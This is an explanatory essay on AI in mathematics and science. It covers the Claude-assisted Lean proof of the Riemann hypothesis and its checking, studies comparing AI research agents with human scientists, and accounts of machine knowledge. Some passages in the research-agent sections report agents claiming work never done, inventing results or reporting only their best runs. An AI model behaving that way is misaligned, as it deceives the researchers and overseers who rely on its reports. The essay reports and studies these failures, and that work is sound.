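Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8 percent of those up to a million. In 1896 mathematicians proved that a fairly simple formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual version of the formula gives about 78,628. The mathematicians could not prove how large such errors can get.

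Bernhard Riemann had linked this question to the zeta function in 1859. The function takes in a complex number, which can be pictured as a point on a map, and returns another. The points where it returns zero determine how far the true count of primes strays from the estimate. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and have little effect on the error. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single vertical line, where the first coordinate is one half. If so, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted, which is about as small as it could be. Computers had confirmed trillions of zeros on the line by 2021, but there are infinitely many to check, and a single one off the line would refute the hypothesis.

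One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps the zeros out of a strip of constant width at the edge of the region where they could lie. Earlier results had excluded only a strip that narrowed higher up the map. Even then, few people expected the full hypothesis to be proved soon. In August Claude had improved a bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported.

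### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He writes in the note that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool he might need for it. The work with Claude began on 6 October and took about six weeks.

They built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting where functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero at every point he wanted to count, with each zero counting many times. The function's limited complexity limits its total number of zeros, so if each point accounts for many of them, there cannot be many points. The function's derivatives determine how many times a zero counts. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method has no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

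Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. They replaced Stepanov's repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which is about √X links for a count of primes up to X, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge describes this as one of "tens" of such moments and says that by the end Claude had "far outpaced" him.

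Part of the starting point for the proof came from a different AI, an OpenAI model. Alpöge writes that he recognized one of its arguments as Stepanov's method, which dates from the 1960s, without the repeated zeros. He and Claude built on that earlier work, as mathematicians normally do, but in this case two of the contributors were AI programs.

This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Anthropic had floated on the stock market the day before. He calls the timing "horrible" and says the cynical explanation is false. A more serious problem is that he has not mastered some of the mathematics. He says his description of those parts paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". So part of the evidence about Claude's role in the steps where it contributed most comes from Claude itself. Anthropic could resolve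 much of this uncertainty by publishing the conversations, which would show who proposed what and how many of Claude's suggestions failed.

In a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". That seems a fair reading of the note, though it leaves open how well the AI would have done with a user of ordinary skill.

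### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They define an even number as twice some whole number, write the two numbers as 2m and 2n, and show that the sum is 2(m + n). If they leave out the last step, the kernel rejects the proof, even if the conclusion is obvious. The kernel checks each step separately, so a proof of 17 million lines takes longer to check than one of 17 lines but is no harder in principle.

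A file can still pass without proving anything of interest, for example if its author misstated the theorem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the people checking Alpöge's files could compare his theorem with a statement he had not written.

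| What might have gone wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Dozens of people compiled the files, all 175,187 of them, without errors |
| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Two independent tools matched it to Mathlib's statement |
| The proof assumes something unproven | They confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's own kernel has a bug | They ran other checkers, written separately and in other languages |
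| The files contain code that interferes with the check | They ran the checkers on an exported copy that cannot execute anything |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks. One of the separate checkers accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mint (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. On 21 November, the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). The files also contain a proof of a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

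The proof could be wrong now only if several programs written by different people all had bugs that let through the same mistake. Mathematicians routinely rely on theorems that have been checked far less.

### The rival proof and the prize

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Masullo was aiming at a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called the approach credible and without major gaps, but within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. On page 522, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. He said the draft was not fit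 to circulate. It may yet become a proof. For now it is evidence that a person working alone had a serious strategy, but not that people were about to solve the problem without AI.

The Clay institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The institute has apparently moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to one of "active" problems. This needs confirming, because the only source is a summary of a Gigazine report that credits the proof to the wrong mathematician.

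### Why mathematics suits AI

During reinforcement learning, a proof checker can score a model's attempts, so the model can practise on problems whose answers aren't in any textbook. The checker also makes enormous searches worthwhile. If a model has one chance in 1,000 of proving something on each attempt, there is a more than 99 percent chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts will succeed, and the checker will identify it. A search for medical discoveries works much less well, because it produces thousands of plausible false leads that only a trial can rule out.

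Long arguments benefit most from a checker. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake. A checker catches each mistake as it happens, so the model can try again and the errors don't accumulate. It is hard to imagine how a person and a language model could have assembled 17 million lines that fit together without a checker.

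After mathematics, programming is the easiest to check because software can run tests, though tests, unlike a proof, cover only the cases somebody thought of. In chemistry and biology, checking a result often requires an experiment that takes days or months and may be inconclusive. One would therefore expect AI to advance in roughly this order even if it had no special talent for mathematics.

A checker cannot determine whether a true statement is worth proving. For example, OpenAI's October release included a method of multiplying matrices that is faster in theory, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the world's computing.

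### New mathematics or old methods

In March, Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are "pretty sure" that a proof needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October he still thought a proof needed something beyond current AI and guessed 2050 as the date, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. If Tao was right in March, Alpöge and Claude produced one or the other. If he was wrong, known methods were enough, and proving the hypothesis didn't require the originality that people assumed it did.

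The evidence so far suggests that the proof makes a new connection. Mathematicians have known for decades that Stepanov's setting resembles the ordinary whole numbers, and many hoped to apply its methods to them. Early reviewers say the proof does this, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

It is much less clear whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof mostly combined things people had already toyed with, whereas the new proof seems at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is deep theory-building and how much is existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London,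 who helped to verify the result, says "we just don't know what the proof is".

The length of the Lean code doesn't show whether the proof is clumsy. Alpöge admits that the code contains a lot of junk, but it also has to prove from scratch every established theorem it uses that Mathlib lacks. Newspapers widely repeated his remark that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he was joking. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians to get a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. At 50 lines a page, the Lean code would fill nearly 350,000 pages, at least 35 times the length Saha expects. Computer scientists call this ratio the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). A high factor would be expected from a clumsy proof, but also from an elegant one that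 needs a great deal of background.

Lean might help answer the question sooner than reading would. A formal proof must define every concept it uses, so mathematicians could list the definitions in Alpöge's files, remove those already in the literature, and check whether any of the others are essential to the proof. Most of them will be trivial bookkeeping. If a few are essential, and other people start using them on other problems, it will be hard to deny that the proof created new mathematics. Mathematicians would still need to find out whether Alpöge or Claude thought of those definitions.

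Of the five accounts of intelligence, this case best supports the one based on accumulated knowledge. Maynard says the proof uses "an awful lot of mathematics", and Claude was strongest in areas where Alpöge had never specialized. Few people could have known all the fields involved well enough to combine them, which is Noah Smith's argument about the burden of knowledge. The result is also excellent evidence of problem-solving power within mathematics, but it doesn't show whether that power comes with ability in other sciences. It is little evidence of how well the model learns from few observations, because a proof needs no observations and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much practice the model had.

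People who think science depends on craft can point to the human contribution. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, but the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was an exception, and the full hypothesis took weeks of guidance from a mathematician who had prepared for years. This suggests guidance still matters on the hardest problems. A good test would be to give the same model what had been published by 6 October and see how far it got with a less expert partner, or with none.

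People who define intelligence as making new explanations reply instead that somebody else asked the question. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to AlphaGo's famous move. Wolf had used that move as his example of a brilliant answer to a question already set, and Riemann set this one in 1859. But every mathematician who worked on the hypothesis was also answering Riemann's question, and nobody thought less of them for it.

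### Beyond what can be checked

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. On this view, the proof is weak evidence of what AI can do in the rest of science, because both the training and the search depended on a perfect way to check answers.

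Shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He also argued that people can no longer say that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to suit it, because they had named this one in advance. That is a strong answer to Marcus's complaint in August. It doesn't show that AI will do well where there is no definite test, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does.

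The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and their main disagreement is about how much of science has a definite test. Much of it does. Engineers can measure whether a battery lasts longer, and chemists can measure whether a compound binds to a protein. But these tests take time and money, so an AI system cannot learn from millions of them as it can from proofs. Simulations are faster and cheaper, but a model trained on a simulation may learn to exploit its errors. Other scientific judgements, such as which anomaly deserves ten years' work, may not be tested until after the scientists involved have retired.

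Bridson nevertheless calls mathematics the canary in the coal mine for science as a whole, and expects discoveries researchers thought were decades away to arrive much sooner. He may be right even if the ability turns out to be narrow, because mathematical problems are holding back many sciences. The clearest evidence of a wider ability would be a comparable run of results in a field where checking is slow and expensive, so a system has to choose a few good attempts instead of making a million.

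## AI research compared with the work of human scientists

Most research outside mathematics has nothing like a proof checker, so comparing AI with human scientists requires judges, and the results depend heavily on who the judges are. The results also depend on how much of the work people did before the AI started, since a system given a good question skips a search that takes many scientists years.

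### Theories about inequality research

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 13 senior researchers, 60 doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of an academic paper make it more likely to discuss racial or gender inequality in its title or abstract. The features included the estimated share of women among the authors and whether the paper appeared in a social science journal. Each participant wrote a theory and made predictions, then saw the results of a machine-learning analysis of real papers and revised the theory.

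A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the analysis, 0 meant agreement no better than chance, and −1 meant complete disagreement. The "combined" columns show how well each group did when its members' predictions were pooled.

| Task | Average model | Average person | Models combined | People combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.475 | 0.584 |
| Gender, single features | 0.624 | 0.578 | 0.693 | 0.731 |
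| Race, pairs of features | 0.400 | 0.128 | 0.528 | 0.348 |

In a fourth task, on pairs of features and gender, both groups averaged about zero.

The average model did at least as well as the average person, and much better on pairs of features and race, where there were 78 pairs to choose from. Pooling generally helped people more than models because people's errors differed more. Only the first of the three differences between the combined scores was statistically significant.

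Two senior academics rated a sample of the theories without knowing who or what had written them, and they preferred the models' theories. But the models' explanations were more than twice as long as the people's, and their diagrams contained more unobserved causes. An AI judge, whose ratings closely matched the academics', gave longer theories higher scores, although their predictions were no better. Li and colleagues describe the extra complexity as partly "ornamental".

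The models also revised their theories more than people did. But people made larger changes when their predictions had been wrong, while the models made changes of about the same size either way. The models' revisions look more like a response to being asked to revise than a result of learning from mistakes.

These results are about typical scholars, not the best ones. Only 17 of the 73 people had published on racial or gender inequality. In the fourth task, those 17 scored 0.118 and the models scored −0.013, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues had already chosen the question and the features, so the contest didn't test whether a model could find a question worth asking.

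### A community of 936 agents

A larger experiment gave AI more of that choice. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, mostly about AI itself. People chose broad themes and supplied computing power and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages, and one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers.

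Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without being told which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
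| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

According to Times Higher Education, 89 percent of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. The novelty scores show only a small human lead, but they may understate the gap because AI judges rarely use the ends of a scale. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that AI ratings of research ideas cluster in the upper middle, even when the instructions encourage extreme scores. The 89 percent figure may also overstate human novelty, because many human authors, with their careers in mind, will describe a small adjustment as a new method.

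The agents' apparent lead in rigour is less secure because, in the experiment, reviewers who read only the text missed errors that running the code revealed, and agents assessed on text alone often overstated null findings. A paper can be clear, carefully qualified and accompanied by data even when its code calculates the wrong thing. However, the agents corrected one another in public and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, which is rare in human fields.

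Without human direction, the agents clustered around small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Their budgets may explain part of this, because small models are cheap to study. But *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports something similar about a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty and generality low. The one or two sentences that set the research area also affected the kind of research the agent did, so even a short instruction can supply part of the judgement.

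### Grading by the people who asked the question

Someone who has spent months on a question may be the best judge of an answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and rented processors for experiments.

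The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed in advance. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors', but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

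Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the research, which is what they needed to do. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. No human team tried the same questions in six days, so the agents were compared with people who had months. But the agents left time and money unused, so a longer deadline might not have helped much. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

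*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later gave newer models a broader test. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and specified what a successful follow-up would have to establish. The subjects included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the work could be done on a computer. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra, each attempted every problem and were told the requirements for success at the start.

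None of the 135 papers met all of them. In 114, the grading found claims of work that was never done, numbers that did not match the logs, or similar faults. Some of these faults may have come from carelessness, since they include mismatches between a paper and its code. Astra's papers passed this integrity check on 11 of 15 problems, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six agents.

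Astra was also the judge, which makes its lead hard to interpret. The standard was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper, and Lee and colleagues did not grade human papers the same way. Still, Astra failed all of its own papers too, and it would be odd for a judge to be biased against its own work.

*ScientistTwo* (2026), by contrast, describes a system whose papers got higher scores from two AI reviewers than the average accepted paper at two leading AI conferences. One of those reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient of the tools available in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, and recommended accepting early drafts of work that the human experts went on to reject. Scores like these show that AI can write papers that AI reviewers rate highly, but they are poor evidence that the papers would impress a scientist who knows the subject.

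### Good ideas on paper

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked specialists in language processing and a language model to write research ideas, which other specialists then judged blind. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel. People widely cited this result as evidence of machine creativity, but that first impression was misleading.

A year later, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or the model. Once reviewers saw the finished work, their scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that scoring each idea separately can't reveal whether a thousand apparently novel ideas are variations on a few templates.

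The models in those experiments are now old, and better ones might do better. The experimental design is still among the best available. Random assignment prevented the most enthusiastic researchers from choosing the ideas they liked, and carrying out the work exposed problems that can be hard to see in a proposal, such as an experiment that needs data nobody has.

### What people supplied

Sakana AI, which makes The AI Scientist, submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 conference workshop. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-made, but not which ones. One paper, which reported that a promising technique for training neural networks didn't help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions and the main conference 32 percent, according to The Brighter Side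 News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

The significance of passing peer review also depends on how many attempts failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports four attempts to take an idea to publication with as little help as possible, and only one succeeded. Three of four papers by a system called Carl passed double-blind review, but Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) notes that people had contributed to them to varying degrees.

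Reviewers can also miss misconduct. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University found that a later version of The AI Scientist and another system, Agent Laboratory, sometimes invented results or ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. He said discovering this took "a lot of sleuthing", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*.

Medicine offers a tougher test than a reviewer's opinion, because a proposed drug can fail. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Researchers tested five on leukaemia cells, and three had some effect. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away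 debris, suggested drugs to test, analysed the results and identified ripasudil as a possible treatment. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil for glaucoma.

| System | What the system did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Ideas, code, experiments and manuscripts | The workshop's theme and the choice of which three papers to submit |
| AI co-scientist | Ranked drug candidates, with reasons | The disease, the final choice of drugs to test and the laboratory work |
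| Robin | A mechanism, drug candidates, experimental plans and data analysis | The disease, the laboratory work and expert instructions for the analysis |

In the last two cases, as with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, a system connected findings from different literatures and people then tested the connection. Many substances harm cancer cells in a dish but never become treatments, so a success rate of three in five is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody can say whether the system chose better than leukaemia specialists would have without testing a comparable list from them in the same way. Ripasudil's effect on cells likewise doesn't show that it would preserve patients' sight.

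Other systems leave people with less to do. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that developed three psychology studies with human participants, while people launched and monitored the experiment and chose among versions of the final figures. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), several agents proposed questions, and another, acting as the head of the laboratory, chose among them for novelty, significance and feasibility. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits. Robot laboratories could remove more of the manual work. But whoever builds an apparatus has already decided much about which questions it can answer, just as whoever chooses the disease has made the most important decision in a search for a drug.

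### A formula for gluons

Theoretical physics needs little equipment, so the human contribution is easier to separate from the rest. In February 2026 a group that included OpenAI staff published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the force binding quarks together. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter in a particular way. They had generally assumed that the simplest contribution to one class of amplitudes was zero. The group found that it isn't zero when the particles' momenta line up in a special way.

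The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, but the expressions rapidly became more complicated as the number of gluons increased. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours producing a proof, which the physicists checked.

Guessing a general formula from a few messy cases is a real contribution, and good theorists are proud of it. It is also the part of physics most like mathematics, because calculation can confirm or refute the guess. People had noticed that the usual assumption might fail, decided the idea was worth pursuing, and produced the cases in which the model found the pattern.

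Tests of physics may also understate what models can do. When researchers at Yale re-graded 250 answers marked as wrong, only 12 contained physics errors. The other 238 were wrong in some other way or not wrong. A model's answers therefore need to be checked before its score is cited as proof that it doesn't understand physics. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model could choose a problem, because the examiner chooses the problems on a test.

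A preprint on quantum gravity that appeared in November is weak evidence for either side until specialists have worked through it. It is disputed, and physicists have no quick way to settle such disputes. A formal proof could show that a theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the world, and the effects that would distinguish theories of quantum gravity are usually far too small to measure.

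### An enzyme and an earlier discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen objected that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times (2026) put the issue in its headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

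Even if every detail of the objection is correct, it doesn't show that Claude copied anyone. Two groups often reach the same result independently, and what a scientist types into one conversation doesn't automatically reach a model working elsewhere, though it might if the company later trained on that conversation. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a record of the model's inputs and disclosing whether the Copenhagen conversations were in its training data.

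If the findings did reach the model, Claude may still have done useful analysis. But someone else would have recognized that this enzyme system deserved years of attention, and that kind of judgment is the hardest ability to find in AI so far. The case also suggests that the more scientists discuss unpublished work with a model, the harder it becomes to show that anything the model finds is its own.

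### Whether scientific taste is a real ability

Shalyt and colleagues find that AI in physics lacks judgement about which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Scientists call this judgement "taste", but it might only be luck. If every project had one chance in ten of mattering and scientists picked projects blindly, about ten in every 10,000 scientists would still have three successes in a row, and their colleagues would probably credit them with good taste.

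The inconsistency of peer review gives the sceptic some support. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

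Most submissions to a conference are neither brilliant nor terrible, and good judges can reasonably disagree about them. Scientific taste matters most for the very best and very worst work. It could also differ from person to person. A chemist, for example, might be good at spotting promising reactions but very bad at judging a colleague's theory. Taste is probably a real ability, but narrower and less reliable than its reputation suggests.

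Bao and colleagues made the largest attempt to measure the quality of AI-generated hypotheses. They extracted the central puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated hypotheses about their own puzzles for novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true, and 6,749 of them returned usable answers. When AI judges rated the same hypotheses, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35.

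A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. It correctly predicted, 69 percent of the time, which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would call more novel. Bao and colleagues compare this with the 61 percent agreement between reviewers and conclude that taste can be "statistically captured". The comparison is loose because the model predicted a scientist's opinion of short hypotheses, while the reviewers judged whole papers. Still, it suggests that part of what scientists call intuition follows patterns a machine can learn.

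Those patterns may not be the ones that lead to discoveries. The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and gave the chance of being true more than twice as much weight as novelty. A model that learned their taste perfectly would also favor safe hypotheses. Measuring taste by later success has problems too. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measures how closely AI ideas match the directions that human research takes next, and estimates their impact from citations to similar human papers. Ideas that follow fashion will do well on both measures, and the citation estimate doesn't work for an idea unlike anything people have published, because there are no similar papers to compare it with.

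A better test would examine the choice of research directly. A research funder could ask several AI systems and respected scientists to rank the same 200 proposals, then fund a random selection regardless of the rankings. After five years, specialists who hadn't seen the rankings would judge the results. The selection should be random because a proposal that everybody admires attracts better people and more money, which can make the admiration look justified. The AI systems would be obsolete before the results came in, but the same proposals, if kept private, could be used to test their successors.

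### Whether AI's taste is improving

The signs are mixed. The AI Scientist paper reports that the system's papers improved with newer underlying models, but an automated reviewer did the scoring, and its decisions matched those of real conferences only about two thirds of the time. Bao and colleagues found that models trained to reason explore a wider range of hypotheses than older chat models, whose ideas are much alike. But all of the models they tested proposed that two things are unrelated less often than human scientists do, even though ruling out a connection can save a field years of work. In the autumn of 2026, the 936 agents still mostly chose small variations on what others had done.

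Improvement could come quickly if AI can learn to recognize good research before it can produce it. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint of this in the AI reviewers that correctly identified many of the faults in their agents' drafts. A company could train a model by rewarding it for research that such a reviewer scores highly, much as it uses a proof checker to train models in mathematics. But both drafts were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or simply reject most of what they see.

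Training a model against a mediocre reviewer could also make matters worse. Li and colleagues' judges gave higher marks to elaborate theories that predicted no better than simple ones, so a model rewarded by such judges would learn to make its theories more elaborate. If many laboratories then used the same model to choose their questions, there might be nobody left to pursue a good idea that it undervalued.

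## Whether a computer model can know and understand

If AI systems learned to choose good questions and answered them better than any person could, they would produce the best science, but they wouldn't necessarily know more than anyone else. A sailor who reads a tide table knows when high water is. Nobody thinks the table itself knows, though it gives the time more accurately than most sailors could work it out. Whether a language model is more like the table or the sailor depends on what it takes to know something, and philosophers disagree about that as much as psychologists disagree about intelligence.

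### Four accounts of knowledge

On the traditional account, people know something if they believe it, it is true, and they have a good reason for believing it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that these three conditions aren't enough. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) repeats a well-known example in which John looks at a field and concludes that there is a sheep in it. The animal he sees is a dog, but there is also a sheep in the field that he can't see. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, yet he is right only by luck.

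The difficult part of deciding whether a language model knows something is establishing its reason for the answer. A model will nearly always give a reason when asked, but it may have produced the answer another way and composed the reason afterwards. Fierro and colleagues suggest either checking the steps of the model's explanation or tracing the answer to training text that states it. Checking the explanation is much easier but shows less, because even a correct explanation may not be how the model reached the answer.

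According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which he set out in 1979, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to have a reason for it. This explains how a toddler can know that there is milk in the cup, and it seems to make it easier for machines to count as knowing things. But the result depends on how the process is defined. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time about capital cities and 60 percent of the time about obscure journal articles, and nine in ten of its questions are about capitals. Its overall accuracy is about 95 percent. If the process is "answering questions", the model's true beliefs about articles probably count as knowledge, but if the process is "answering questions about obscure articles", they don't. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It applies to people too, but it is especially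 awkward for AI in science, where a model's accuracy on settled questions may be a poor guide to its reliability on new ones.

Ernest Sosa compares a believer to an archer. One gust may blow a skilfully shot arrow off course and another may blow it back, so that it hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. For Sosa, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's ability, so John's belief about the sheep isn't knowledge. Memory is an ability, so a model that repeats an answer from its training text may know it, just as a student may know what a lecturer said. Contamination ruins a test of discovery, but it doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge.

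On Sosa's account, a model that finds a proof after many failed attempts, and can't tell that it has succeeded, is lucky. If a proof checker picks out the successful attempt, the model and the checker share the credit, because the success comes from their combined ability.

Linda Zagzebski's stricter version requires the believer to be motivated by truth. It was the most popular of five definitions that Fierro and colleagues put to philosophers and computer scientists, and 62 percent of the philosophers agreed with it. A model that learns from reward learns to do whatever earns the reward, which leads to true answers when only true answers pass the test. When false answers also pass, the model may give those instead, as the research agents that invented results did.

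Timothy Williamson thinks it is a mistake to try to build knowledge out of belief and other ingredients. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he treats knowing as a basic state of mind that one can have only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are both ways of knowing, and believing is something like trying to know. On this view, no amount of evidence about a model's accuracy can show by itself that the model knows something, because one must also establish that the model has states of mind. Fierro and colleagues translate Williamson's view into the requirement that a model include a statement in its "knowledge bank". Of the philosophers they surveyed, 84 percent rejected that definition, but a database could satisfy it, so the result is little evidence for or against Williamson's own view.

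Goldman, Sosa and the traditional account all treat belief as part of knowledge. Williamson doesn't, although he thinks whoever knows something also believes it. Colin Radford denied even that. He described a man who gives correct dates in a history quiz but is convinced he is guessing, because he has forgotten that he learned them. If Radford is right, a machine might know things without believing them. Most philosophers think he is wrong, so arguments that machines can know things usually have to show that machines can have beliefs.

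### Whether language models have beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires, intentions, understanding and knowledge. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer mental states from them. Answering a question is evidence of knowing the answer, knowing something implies believing it, and acting on a request implies an intention. They reject the reply that the system is "just" predicting tokens, since one could equally say that a brain is just cells exchanging signals. They also argue that models can have beliefs even though they sometimes make things up and reason badly, since people do the same and still have beliefs.

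The argument depends heavily on its first step. A satellite navigation system also answers questions about the distance to Leeds, in a loose sense, and few people would say that it believes anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a language model can also explain its answer, draw conclusions from it and withdraw it when someone points out a mistake. That is a good reply, but it means that the evidence for belief is how well the model's answers fit together, which researchers can test.

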